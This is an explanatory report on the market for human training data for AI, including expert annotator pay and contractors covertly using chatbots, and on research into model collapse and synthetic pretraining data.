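Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds reinforcement learning environments, in July 2026. Dina (2026) points out in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Foody had personally invested in Deeptune, so the deal may partly reflect his own financial interests. Owning an environment builder would also protect Mercor's business if environments replaced human feedback in some settings, which some researchers think could happen. People still have to design most environments, although developers are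 trying to generate them automatically.

Demand has shifted from simple labelling towards expert work, though generalist work continues. In September 2025 xAI laid off about 500 generalist annotators and said it would greatly expand its team of specialist tutors. On Prolific, a British platform for data work, experts now make up 30% of participants, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Among generalists, 凤凰网 describes a former online tutor who plays one-minute recordings at a tenth of normal speed and marks, to the millisecond, when each speaker starts and stops. Nobody had told him what the work was for, but he guessed that he was helping chatbots hold more natural conversations. An aspiring screenwriter recorded himself asking for a fitness plan while banging pots and pans in his kitchen.

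People also grade chatbots' conversations with ordinary users. A Mercor contractor rated conversations in which users, many apparently in Malaysia and Vietnam, practised their English with a chatbot. She judged whether the chatbot had followed instructions and used a suitable tone. A developer can collect millions of such conversations at almost no extra cost. But a learner may thank the chatbot for a wrong correction, so the developer still needs someone who can spot the mistake.

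### Pay and the shortage of experts

Advertised pay varies widely by profession.

| Work | Advertised or typical pay per hour | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks | $12–25 | Mercor, from job-site data, in Dagens PS |
| Average AI trainer | $31 | Mercor, from job-site data, in Dagens PS |
| Software engineers | up to $120 | Recruiters' adverts, Bloomberg via PYMNTS |
| Lawyers | $60–150 | Mercor's adverts, in Dagens PS |
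| Condensed matter physicists | $170 | Recruiters' adverts, Bloomberg via PYMNTS |
| Doctors | $110–250 | Mercor's adverts, in Dagens PS |
| Civil rights attorneys | up to $400 | Recruiters' adverts, Bloomberg via PYMNTS |

Adverts can exaggerate pay. Dagens PS cites a Finnish broadcaster's report about a company that advertised at least €26 an hour for labelling data in Swedish, while workers on LinkedIn described pay as low as €3. Even so, a developer that offers a lawyer $150 an hour must expect her to add something a model can't supply more cheaply.

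Peter McIntyre, chief executive of Trajectory Labs, argues that the supply of experts limits how fast developers can get new training environments. His company builds environments for several frontier developers. Some of these environments train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. Their tasks have to come from specialists in attacking AI systems. McIntyre told the publication Transformer that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire" and that builders who try to go faster will "just produce slop".

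McIntyre has a commercial interest in this claim, because a shortage of experts makes his company's environments more valuable. So does Foody, who says demand from AI developers is three to four times what Mercor can supply. PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) reports that he also wrote, when Mercor raised the money, that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models become more capable. Both men probably know the market better than any outsider, but an AI developer's purchasing records would be better evidence.

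Many contractors describe having more workers than work. A writer whom 凤凰网 calls Katya joined a project similar to an earlier one, but the work was harder and paid $8 an hour less. On another project, she and her colleagues dropped whatever they were doing to claim new tasks before the tasks ran out. A communications specialist told Bianet that after her project tripled its workforce, her paid work fell from 20 hours a week to a total of three hours over her last two weeks. Vendors would have little reason to cut pay and ration work if they were short of people like her.

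The accounts are consistent if only some kinds of expertise are scarce. Writers have lost work to chatbots, and many are looking for jobs. Very few people are expert at attacking AI systems, and those who are can find well-paid work elsewhere. Mercor says it accepts only 1% to 2% of applicants, so it could turn away thousands of people and still not find enough of the people it wants.

Better models could make the shortage worse even if the number of experts stays the same. Once a model can do the work of an average accountant, that accountant can no longer easily write a task the model fails. The developer then needs a more specialised accountant, or one willing to spend much longer on each task. This supports McIntyre's claim, at least while developers rely on people to find the hard problems.

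### When the annotator uses AI

The figures for human data also include some data that people made with the help of AI. Data companies prohibit this because they sell verified human expertise, and because training on model output can cause model collapse, a loss of quality and diversity. Mercor's contractors work under software that tracks what they do on their computers. The companies say they need such software to record hours accurately and to prevent cheating, by which they mean using AI.

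Monitoring software doesn't always stop workers from using chatbots. The retail expert who was trying to stump models had her time limit per task cut from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring, pasted her prompt into Copilot and ChatGPT, and asked how to change it so that they couldn't answer. She then asked another chatbot whether the prompt sounded AI-written and, if it did, had the chatbot make it sound more human. The developer would have received the prompt as expert human data.

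Researchers have found similar behaviour in cheaper kinds of online work. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform to summarise research abstracts. Using keystrokes and a classifier that detects synthetic text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. In a follow-up on Prolific, described in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30% of workers used one when given no instructions about AI. Asking workers not to use language models and making them harder to use, for instance by blocking copy and paste, cut the rate by about half.

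These rates may not apply to expert work in 2026. Expert contractors earn more and work under closer surveillance, which should discourage cheating. But today's models are far more useful to them than 2023 models were to people summarising abstracts, and shrinking time limits give them a stronger reason to cheat.

How much this matters depends on what the model contributed. The retail expert used AI to find a harder question, but she could still check the answer herself. A task the model fails may also be good training material, whoever thought of it. But when a contractor asks a chatbot which of two responses is better and submits its choice, the developer pays a human rate for AI feedback it could have generated itself, and any mistakes the chatbot makes enter the training data as human judgements.

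Vendors also use AI openly. Foody says Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models (inference) as on its employees' salaries. That comparison leaves out contractors, and PYMNTS doesn't report how much of the inference spending goes toward preparing training data. As vendors and contractors use models more, a developer's spending on "human data" becomes a less reliable measure of how much of that data came from people.

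## What theory says about training on a model's own output

Data vendors forbid their contractors to use chatbots partly because of the risk of model collapse. If each model learned only from the previous model's text, small errors could build up over the generations. A developer that stopped buying human data would face the same risk on a larger scale. Researchers have worked out when collapse happens for models simple enough to solve exactly. The outcome depends mostly on what the training data contains besides the model's own output.

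### A bell curve trained on itself

The simplest example is a Gaussian, or bell curve, which has only two adjustable numbers. The mean gives its centre, and the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, gives its spread. For example, the heights of adults in a town might follow a Gaussian with a mean of 170 cm and a variance of 100 cm² (a standard deviation of 10 cm). A method called maximum likelihood trains a model on the heights of M of these adults by choosing the mean and variance that make the measurements most probable. It sets the mean to the average of the M heights and the variance to their average squared distance from that average.

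The fitted variance is slightly too small on average, because the M heights are closer to their own average than to the true mean of 170. The expected fitted variance is (1 − 1/M) times the true variance.

Now use the model to generate M new heights, discard the old ones and fit a second model to the new. Its expected variance is smaller by the same factor again, so after n generations

expected variance = original variance × (1 − 1/M)^n.

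With M = 100, the model loses 1% of its variance per generation and has about 37% left after 100 generations. The missing 63% becomes error in the mean. Each model's mean differs from the previous model's by a random amount, and nothing corrects it back towards 170 cm. After 100 generations, the mean is typically off by about 8 cm. The last model generates heights that vary too little and are probably too high or too low on average.

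The standard correction for the shrinkage, dividing by M − 1 instead of M when averaging the squared distances, doesn't prevent collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, prove that even with corrected estimates the variance falls to zero with probability 1. This happens because the random errors multiply. A variance that rises by 10% in one generation and falls by 10% in the next ends up 1% lower (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99). A few runs with huge variances keep the average at 100, while nearly all the others shrink. With 100 samples, a typical run still loses about 1% of its variance per generation.

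How fast this happens depends on the sample size. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) derives a bound for the corrected version. With 100 samples, the standard deviation has a guaranteed 95% chance of falling below a tenth of its original value within about 2,100 generations. With a million samples, the bound is about 21 million generations. The true times are shorter, but they also grow in proportion to the sample size, and no developer will train millions of models in a row.

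Rare words disappear much sooner than common ones. If a model perfectly learns the word frequencies in a large body of text and generates a new body of the same size, a word that appeared once in the original has a 37% chance of being missing. Once it is missing, no later model can learn it. In the model Suresh and colleagues analyse, a word that appeared 100 times in the original text has at least a 63% chance of surviving 100 generations, while a word that appeared once has at most about a 3% chance. Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare cases "early collapse" and the shrinking towards a single repeated output "late collapse".

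These calculations leave out two kinds of error that Shumailov and colleagues expect in real networks. A model may be too simple for the data, as a single bell curve would be for a population with two peaks. The training procedure may also fail to find the best fit. Larger samples fix neither problem, so real models could deteriorate faster than the bell curve in these calculations.

### The language-model experiment

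Shumailov and colleagues also tested OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million weights. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and its perplexity on the articles fell from 115 to 34. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better, and a perplexity of 34 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens.

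To make training data for the next generation, the researchers cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. This gave them a synthetic dataset as large as the original. They fine-tuned the next model on it, had that model write another dataset, and repeated the process. They ran each experiment five times.

In one version, they trained for five epochs (passes through the data) and kept none of the original text. They report a loss of performance "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". Since the original model scored 34, this probably means perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, to 54–62, which is still far better than 115. In the other version, they trained for ten epochs and included a random 10% of the original text in every generation, and performance got only slightly worse.

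The samples Shumailov and colleagues print look worse than the averages. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Because the output was repetitive, they tried penalising repetition, but this made later models worse, doubling their perplexity compared with the original.

The two versions suggest that a small amount of original text helps a great deal, but they don't prove it, because the number of epochs also differed. Shumailov and colleagues also generated text with beam search, which may explain some of the damage. Beam search looks for a highly probable continuation, so it favours common phrases more than random sampling would. A model that always writes the most likely sentence loses variety even if it has learned the original text perfectly.

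### Keeping the original data

A developer has no reason to delete its web archive after training a model, so *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares two policies. Under replacement, each model trains only on the previous model's output, while under accumulation it trains on the original data plus the output of all earlier models.

Their mathematical example is linear regression, which predicts one number from a weighted sum of others, such as a flat's rent from its size and age. The first model learns from T real examples, each with d inputs and a label, the number to be predicted, that includes random noise of variance σ². Its expected error is σ²d/(T − d − 1). The model then labels T examples for the next model, with fresh noise added to the labels.

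Under replacement, each generation's noise adds as much error as the first generation's did, so after n generations the error is n times as large. Under accumulation, the data added in generation i makes up only 1/i of the total, so its noise moves the fitted weights only 1/i as far. Error is measured in squares, so the contribution is 1/i². The total is the first model's error multiplied by

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²,

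which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also consider a policy in which the dataset grows as it does under accumulation but contains only the latest model's output. The terms are then 1/i instead of 1/i², so their sum grows slowly but without limit.

| Training data in each generation | Error after 10 generations | After 100 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model's output, fixed amount | 10 | 100 | no limit |
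| Latest model's output, growing amount | 2.9 | 5.2 | no limit |
| Original data plus all models' output | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.64 |

(The error of the first model is 1.)

By the hundredth generation the original data is only 1% of the total, and no one has added to it, yet it still keeps the error within the limit. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the result for average error. *Context Collapse* (2026) strengthens it by proving that, with probability 1, error diverges when new data replaces old and stays under control when data accumulates.

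Gerstgrasser and colleagues then trained language models with 9 million to 125 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Replacing the training data with the previous model's output made each generation worse at predicting the original stories. When they added the output to the existing data instead, later models were as good as the first or slightly better. When they let the synthetic dataset grow but left out the original stories, the models still deteriorated, but more slowly. The later models benefited from keeping a fixed set of original stories in their training data, even though those stories were also synthetic, written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

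Accumulation worked less well for models that generate pictures of faces. Their error kept rising, though much more slowly than under replacement, and they stopped producing details such as glasses. These networks are tiny by current standards, and larger pretraining experiments are needed to test whether the result carries over to web text.

### When more data stops helping

A limit on the error means only that later models don't get much worse. It doesn't mean they get better. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, ask whether a developer with a mixture of real and synthetic data can keep improving a model by adding more of both. They also use linear regression, but assume that the synthetic examples follow a slightly wrong rule. The size of the mistake, c², stays the same however many examples there are. If a share s of the n examples is synthetic, the error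 is approximately

σ²d/n + s²c².

The first term shrinks as the dataset grows, but the second doesn't depend on n, so the error levels off at s²c² unless the synthetic share falls towards zero. Dohmatob and colleagues call this strong model collapse, and they stress that it can happen when as little as 1% of the data is synthetic. At that share, though, the second term is only c²/10,000. If the noise and the mistake are equally large (σ² = c²), the second term exceeds the first only once the developer has more than 10,000 examples per input, compared with more than four when half the data is synthetic.

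Dohmatob and colleagues saw the beginning of this effect in a test with GPT-2, a 2019 language model. With synthetic stories mixed into its training data, the model improved more slowly as the dataset grew. They expect the improvement to stop eventually, but the experiment was too small to show that.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues add unlimited synthetic data without causing collapse, which seems to contradict this, but much of the disagreement is over how to define collapse. They say that a model has collapsed when its error grows without limit over successive generations, while Dohmatob and colleagues say it has collapsed when more data no longer reduces the error. Accumulating synthetic data keeps the error bounded but doesn't reduce it. After 100 generations, the dataset is 100 times as large and the error is 1.6 times the original, whereas the same amount of new real data would have cut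 the error to roughly a hundredth of the original.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume that errors in synthetic data are random and come from earlier models' limited samples. Dohmatob and colleagues assume a fixed error, whose source they don't specify, and a developer who can't tell good synthetic examples from bad ones. *Strong Model Collapse* would apply to a developer who filled half its dataset with a weak model's unchecked answers, but not to one whose synthetic examples were more accurate than the human ones. According to *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), later critics have argued that the severity of collapse in general depends on strong assumptions and may be lower in realistic training.

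### How much real data a loop needs

In the town example, suppose each generation still trains on 100 heights, but on average 10 come from real people and 90 from the previous model. The real heights pull the mean back towards 170 and restore some of the lost spread, so the expected variance settles at about 95% of the original instead of falling to zero. With only one real height in 100, it settles at about 66%. But if each generation trains on 10,000 heights, 1% real heights is enough to keep the variance above 99% of the original, so the number of real examples matters as well as their share.

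Theoretical papers from 2025 and 2026 consistently find that a little real data changes the outcome, but they differ on how much is enough. *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (Borkar, 2025) proves that the long-run behaviour depends on whether an outside source keeps contributing samples, "howsoever minor" the contribution. Borkar calls the result with an outside source degeneration, to distinguish it from collapse. The town with one real height in 100 illustrates the difference, because its model never shrinks to a single height but has lost a third of the variance.

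A good model requires more than avoiding total collapse. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that more human data is needed than earlier work implied, and cites evidence that small, fixed proportions are not enough. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes a similar result, in which a loop needs a non-negligible share of real data and a training procedure that doesn't amplify small errors. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) uses measurements from one generation to estimate the probability of failure within a limited number of generations, each with a fixed quota of fresh real data.

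In all these cases, the real data has to be independent of the model, but it doesn't have to be new. If the town had measured a million people in 1990, the developer could draw a different set of 10 heights from the old records for each generation, and the calculation would barely change. The townspeople might have grown taller since then, but more careful use of synthetic data wouldn't fix outdated records.

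Under ideal conditions, a loop can do without real data after the first generation if it generates enough synthetic data. In the regression example, a synthetic dataset that grows in proportion to the generation number adds errors of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their total grows without limit. If the dataset grows with the square of the generation number, the errors are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and the total stays below 1.65. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) proves a more general result for datasets that grow slightly faster than in proportion. This approach can take a lot of computing, because with squares the hundredth generation needs 10,000 times as much data as the first. It also works only if sampling is the sole source of error, since generating more examples from a model with a systematic mistake repeats the mistake.

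### Checking the output

In the cases discussed so far, each model trained on whatever the previous one produced. A developer can also generate many answers and keep only the good ones. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, show how much this can help with a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. They trained it on 200,000 examples to find the eigenvalues of five-by-five matrices, a standard calculation in linear algebra. Its answers were within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of new matrices. When it produced 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of them. But the model's own probabilities were a poor guide to which candidates were good, as the one it rated most probable was accurate for only 19.2% of matrices.

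Feng and colleagues then work out how good a check has to be, for questions with two possible answers. Suppose the generator is wrong with probability p, and the check keeps a share φ of the right answers and a share ψ of the wrong ones. The right answers that survive make up (1 − p)φ of the original total, and the wrong ones pψ. The right answers are in the majority as long as

p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ).

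For example, suppose a generator is wrong 70% of the time and a check keeps 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the check keeps 270 right ones and 210 wrong ones. A model trained on unlimited data filtered this way would learn to answer every question correctly, even though the generator was usually wrong. If the generator were wrong 80% of the time, the check would keep 180 right answers and 240 wrong ones, and the new model would learn to answer every question incorrectly. The switch is this abrupt only because the theory assumes unlimited data.

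In experiments too, checks didn't need to be perfect to help. A new transformer was trained on 10 million eigenvalue answers written by an earlier model, the generator, which had learned from one-fiftieth as much data. When the answers were unchecked, the new model did worse than the generator. With a perfect check, it was nearly twice as accurate as the generator. It still did better than the generator when the check kept all the right answers but let through about half of the wrong ones.

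Feng and colleagues also tried news summaries, where no program can check whether an answer is right. They fine-tuned Llama-2, a 2023 model from Meta, on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 articles with professional summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. The best result came from keeping the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the professional ones. A model trained on these did better than one trained on all the professional summaries. This selection required a human summary of every article, so a developer without those summaries couldn't have done it.

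Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but using it to choose which of Llama-2's summaries to train on worked no better than choosing at random. Choosing the summaries to which Llama-2 assigned the highest probability did improve the next model. Feng and colleagues point out that this model had learned from articles the first one had never trained on. Journalists had written those articles, so the process still included new human text.

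Whether a model can check its own work depends on the generation-verification gap, the improvement it gets by generating several answers and keeping those it judges to be good. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Song and colleagues tested models from Alibaba's Qwen-1.5 family on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When the models reasoned step by step before judging an answer right or wrong, the relative gap was about zero for the smallest model (0.5 billion weights), 4.0% for the 7-billion model and 3.4% for the largest (72 billion). When they judged through a multiple-choice question instead, the gap was 7.5% for the 7-billion model but −6.1% for the 14-billion one, whose judgements made its answers worse.

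These models are old, and current ones may judge much better, but the reason for a gap hasn't changed. It takes some work to find two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to 8,633, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 is right. A date of birth can't be checked by calculation, so a model that can't recall one usually won't recognise it either, and asking for 50 guesses won't help. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* adds that models asked to refine their own text usually stop improving after a few rounds.

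### The data processing inequality

A more general objection holds that no self-training loop can work, because a model can't add information about the world by talking to itself. It rests on a theorem from information theory. Let X be the facts about the world, Y the training data and Z anything the model writes. The mutual information I(X;Y) measures, in bits, how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. If the world affects the model's writing only through the training data, the data processing inequality states that

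I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

The proof takes one line. The information that Y and Z together give about X can be split in two ways:

I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z).

Here X is the facts about the world, Y is the training data, and Z is the model's writing. I(X;Y) is the amount of information Y contains about X, and a bar means "given". Given the training data, the model's writing adds no information about the world, so I(X;Z|Y) is zero. The chain rule for mutual information states that I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z). Since I(X;Y|Z) can't be negative, I(X;Z) can't exceed I(X;Y). For example, if the training data contains no clue about how a town's mayor voted in a secret ballot, the model can't find out by writing about the mayor, however much it writes.

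The theorem is correct, but its measure of information doesn't account for the computation needed to derive one thing from another. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, so by this measure a perfect chess manual would add nothing to them. The manual would still help a player who had only the rules, because she could never work it out herself.

Finzi and colleagues treat this as a paradox in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026). Standard measures of information assume an observer with unlimited computing power, who already sees everything that follows from the data. The paper proposes a measure called epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. It excludes content that looks random to that observer, such as the output of a good random-number program. Processing data can increase its epiplexity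 even when it adds no information by the standard measures. Finzi and colleagues report that their estimates of epiplexity track how well models perform after training on the data.

A model can therefore learn a lot from its own output in subjects where the answers follow from information it already has, such as mathematics and much of programming. It still can't deduce next year's news, an unpublished measurement or what a particular group of users wants.

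A check can also bring in information from outside. An accept-or-reject verdict carries at most one bit, and picking the best of 50 answers at most 5.6 bits, but a training run can use millions of verdicts. The inequality then no longer limits the model to its original training data, because the check adds information from the world, whether the verdict comes from a person or an instrument.

### What the theorems imply for automation

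A company that stops receiving new human data won't necessarily suffer model collapse. It still has its archive, and the results on accumulation suggest that keeping the archive in the training data prevents the worst of the damage. The collapse Shumailov and colleagues describe would be a danger for a company that lost or contaminated its old data, so there is good reason to keep text from before chatbots and to label synthetic text.

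The removal test measures progress, though, which the archive alone does not guarantee. The theory suggests that progress comes from checking the model's output. A program can run some of these checks, and AI systems could also run experiments and learn from the measurements. People have to write other checks, such as an accountant's rubric, but a developer can keep using those it already has.

A check may become less useful as models change. Llama-3 did no better than random choice, which suggests that a check's value depends on which model's answers it is checking, and a new model will make different mistakes from the old one. Feng and colleagues also found in simulations that with a weak check, training on about 10,000 selected examples worked better than training on more, presumably because with too many examples the new model also learned the check's mistakes. A developer relying on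 a fixed set of imperfect rubrics might therefore make good progress for a while and then need better ones.

AI systems might be able to write those better rubrics. The company would then need to check them reliably, and it would have to pay an accountant only if no program or model could do that well enough.

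## Experiments that replace human text with synthetic text

The training sets of language models have grown much faster than the amount of text on the web, so researchers have tried training models on text that other models wrote. A company that stopped receiving new human text could use the same methods to rewrite its archive. The experiments give some idea of how much new writing a rewritten archive can replace, though they were run at a much smaller scale than the training of the largest commercial models.

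### How much text there is

The best-known estimate of the amount of text on the indexed web comes from *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), who later updated it with figures for 2024. They estimate that Google's index contains about 250 billion pages, with an average of about 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At four bytes per token, that is roughly 440 trillion tokens. All three numbers are uncertain, and their simulation of that uncertainty gives a median of 510 trillion tokens and a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

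Much of this text is too poor to train on. Villalobos and colleagues assume that developers can use 10% to 40% of it after removing duplicates. They also allow for repeated training on the same text, which they think can make it worth up to five times as much. They estimate the effective stock at about 400 trillion tokens. For example, keeping 20% of the 510 trillion tokens and counting each one four times gives 408 trillion, of which only about 100 trillion would be distinct.

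The largest training sets in 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, they would reach 400 trillion tokens in a little over four years. Villalobos and colleagues therefore predicted that developers would use up the stock of human text between 2026 and 2032, with a median estimate of 2028.

Public information is too vague to test this forecast. The trend implies training sets of about 58 trillion tokens in 2026, but in their EU summaries, OpenAI and Anthropic say only that they each used more than 10 trillion. That would be true whether the trend had continued or stopped in 2024. The forecast also excludes private text, such as emails and company documents.

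### Using the same text again

A developer short of text can simply train on it more than once. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains a law, fitted by Muennighoff and colleagues in 2023, in which each extra pass through the text is worth less than the one before. With U different tokens and R extra passes, the text is worth as much as

U + U × c × (1 − e^(−R/c))

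tokens of fresh text, where c is a constant that measures how slowly repeated text loses its value. However large R gets, the total never exceeds U × (1 + c). If c were 4, four extra passes would make the text worth 3.5 times its actual size, eight would make it worth 4.5 times, and no number of passes would make it worth more than five times.

Extra passes can do harm in practice, although they never do in this formula. In *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026), models trained on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text predicted unseen text best after about five passes. By the 32nd pass, the perplexity of the larger model (336 million weights) had risen from about 130 to about 2,000 because it was memorising its training text. This was a single run on a tiny dataset, and larger datasets may allow more repetition.

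In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to delay this damage. They considered a developer with 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited computing power. Their main tool was weight decay, which makes memorising harder by pulling a model's weights towards zero during training. The best weight decay for their largest models was about 30 times the usual value. They also used ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions.

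Standard training would need an estimated 5.17 times as much text to match the combined method. That estimate compares the limits of fitted curves, as if the developer could train infinitely many models of infinite size. In a more practical result, a single model trained to imitate an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the benefit of ensembling at an eighth of the size.

Kim and colleagues expect the saving to persist with more text, but 200 million tokens is only 1/50,000 of 10 trillion. Even if the full saving persisted at that scale, it would happen only once and would offset less than two years of growth in text requirements, which increase by a factor of 2.4 a year.

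### How developers generate text

In rewriting, a model takes the facts from an existing document and presents them differently. For example, it might turn a rambling forum post about descaling a kettle into a list of questions and answers. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper from the French AI company PleIAs, lists models from Kimi, MiniMax and Nvidia among recent major releases that used some form of rewriting.

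A model can also write textbook-like material from a seed, such as a keyword or an outline. Given the word "kettle", it might write a chapter on boiling and limescale with exercises at the end. With this method, most of the facts come from what the model learned in training, so it's more likely to get them wrong.

Microsoft's Phi models made this approach well known. The company trained Phi-1.5, a 2023 model with 1.3 billion weights, mostly on synthetic textbooks, and the model matched the test scores of much larger ones. Later Phi models, including Phi-4, brought back selected web text. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) note in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* that Microsoft, in its report on Phi-4, credits synthetic text with improving reasoning. Microsoft also acknowledges in that report that such text can have a weaker basis in fact and can make models invent facts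 more often.

In fully synthetic pretraining, the developer trains the new model on generated text and leaves out the original human text. The developer may have produced the generated text by rewriting the originals, by generating new text from seeds, or both.

All of these methods still use human work. They need the text that the generating model learned from, source documents or seeds, and researchers to choose the prompts and the benchmarks for success. Nearly all of this work is finished before generation starts, so it belongs to the existing stock of human input.

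### Mixing synthetic and human text

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models to compare web text, synthetic text and mixtures of the two. The models had 100 million to 3 billion weights and trained on up to 200 billion tokens. The web text came from Common Crawl without quality filtering. Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, rewrote some of this text in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers. It also wrote textbook chapters from seeds taken from the rest.

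Models trained only on rewritten text did about as well as models trained only on web text, and those trained only on synthetic textbooks did clearly worse. Mixtures did better than either kind of synthetic text alone. At the larger data budgets, a model trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text could reach the same loss five to ten times as fast as one trained on web text alone.

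In a finer search, Kang and colleagues found that the best share of rewritten text settled at about 30%. The search tried 20% and 50% but nothing in between, so the 30% was presumably read off a curve. The main experiments gave similar results for 33% and 67%, so the exact share mattered little.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) got a different answer in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* They worked mainly at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. They had a model with 1 billion weights rewrite educational web pages in four formats, then trained models with 1.2 billion weights on 21 billion tokens and averaged the models' scores on 12 benchmarks.

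| Format of the rewritten text | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half web text |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical problems with solutions | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables, each with a question and answer | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

The unrewritten pages scored 11.82, and DCLM, a carefully filtered web collection, scored 13.77. Niklaus and colleagues conclude that mixtures always do better, but for mathematical problems the difference is only 0.11 points, less than the change from repeating a run with a different random starting point. Mathematical problems on their own scored well above both kinds of web text.

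When Niklaus and colleagues varied the synthetic share from 10% to 90%, every mixture beat DCLM, and the best mixtures were 60% to 80% synthetic. That is at least twice the share that Kang and colleagues recommend. The quality of the web text doesn't explain the gap, because Kang and colleagues used unfiltered pages, which should have favored a larger synthetic share.

A likelier explanation is that the two groups measured success differently. Kang and colleagues measured how well a model predicts human text, mostly from The Pile, a varied collection of English writing. Training on web text prepares a model well for that. Niklaus and colleagues used benchmarks made up largely of questions, and three of their four synthetic formats contain questions and answers. The fourth, tutorials, gained least from rewriting. Niklaus and colleagues warn that part of the improvement may come from matching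 the format of the tests. Their synthetic text also lowered scores on tests of common sense, and adding web text raised them again.

Both groups found that text from a larger generator isn't necessarily better for training. In Kang and colleagues' tests, text from Llama-3 with 70 billion weights was no more useful than text from the version with 8 billion. Niklaus and colleagues saw almost no benefit from using generators above 1 billion weights, even when the model being trained had 6.2 billion. This suggests that rewriting helps mainly by presenting old material in new ways, since a small model has little knowledge to pass on to a larger one.

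Variety in synthetic text seems to matter more than how closely the generating model follows instructions. Qwen 3 followed the instructions for writing mathematical problems every time, but more than three-quarters of its outputs in one sample of 10,000 opened with the same word. SmolLM2 gave a complete solution only 68% of the time, yet models trained on its more varied output learned more.

The evidence for mixing human and synthetic text is reasonably good for small models. The largest direct comparisons between mixtures and synthetic text alone used models with 1 billion weights trained on 200 billion tokens, or 3 billion weights trained on 50 billion tokens. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on at least 50 times as much text as the longest of these runs used. Kang and colleagues extrapolated their curves to models with 400 billion weights, where synthetic text looked less useful than for small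 models, and they call for tests at that scale. They trained only one generation of models, so their results don't show whether repeated rounds of training on synthetic text would lead to model collapse.

### Training on a rewritten encyclopedia

PleIAs went furthest in replacing web text. Its SYNTH dataset contains almost 80 billion tokens of generated text based mainly on 58,698 Wikipedia articles. The European Open Source AI Index dates Baguettotron, a 321-million-parameter model trained on SYNTH, to November 2025.

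To make the dataset, PleIAs first trained a model to write questions about a passage. A program varied the questions by type, difficulty, language and the kind of person asking. A second model then received the question, the original passage and a related passage, and wrote an answer with its reasoning. About 20% of the questions called for a refusal, a correction or an uncertain answer, because a model trained only on confident answers learns to give one every time. The pipeline started with about 80 million tokens of seed text and produced roughly 1,000 tokens for each one.

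*It's All Training* compares three models that have about 600 million weights each and differ only in their pretraining data. The model trained on SYNTH beat the ones trained on Wikipedia and on educational PDFs by 16 to 17 percentage points on multiple-choice tests and by 11 to 14 on open questions. It came within five points of Qwen3-0.6B, a similar-sized Alibaba model trained on far more text.

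These are a vendor's results for its own product. The comparison favours SYNTH because the SYNTH model was trained on question answering throughout, while the other two were trained on it only briefly at the end. Even after that training, those two models scored no better than chance on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test.

SYNTH compared much less favorably when Niklaus and colleagues trained their own models on existing datasets. It scored 10.03, below DCLM's 13.77 and the scores of the other three synthetic datasets they tried. They were developing a competing dataset, and they asked models to continue text rather than hold a conversation, which may have put SYNTH at a disadvantage. Still, the result makes it hard to accept that 58,698 articles can replace the web.

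PleIAs' *SYNTH* announcement argues that standard benchmarks amount to collections of school exercises. If so, an encyclopedia covers much of what they test, and a model can score well without most of the knowledge people go to the web for. The SYNTH models did lag on tests where broad web knowledge helps.

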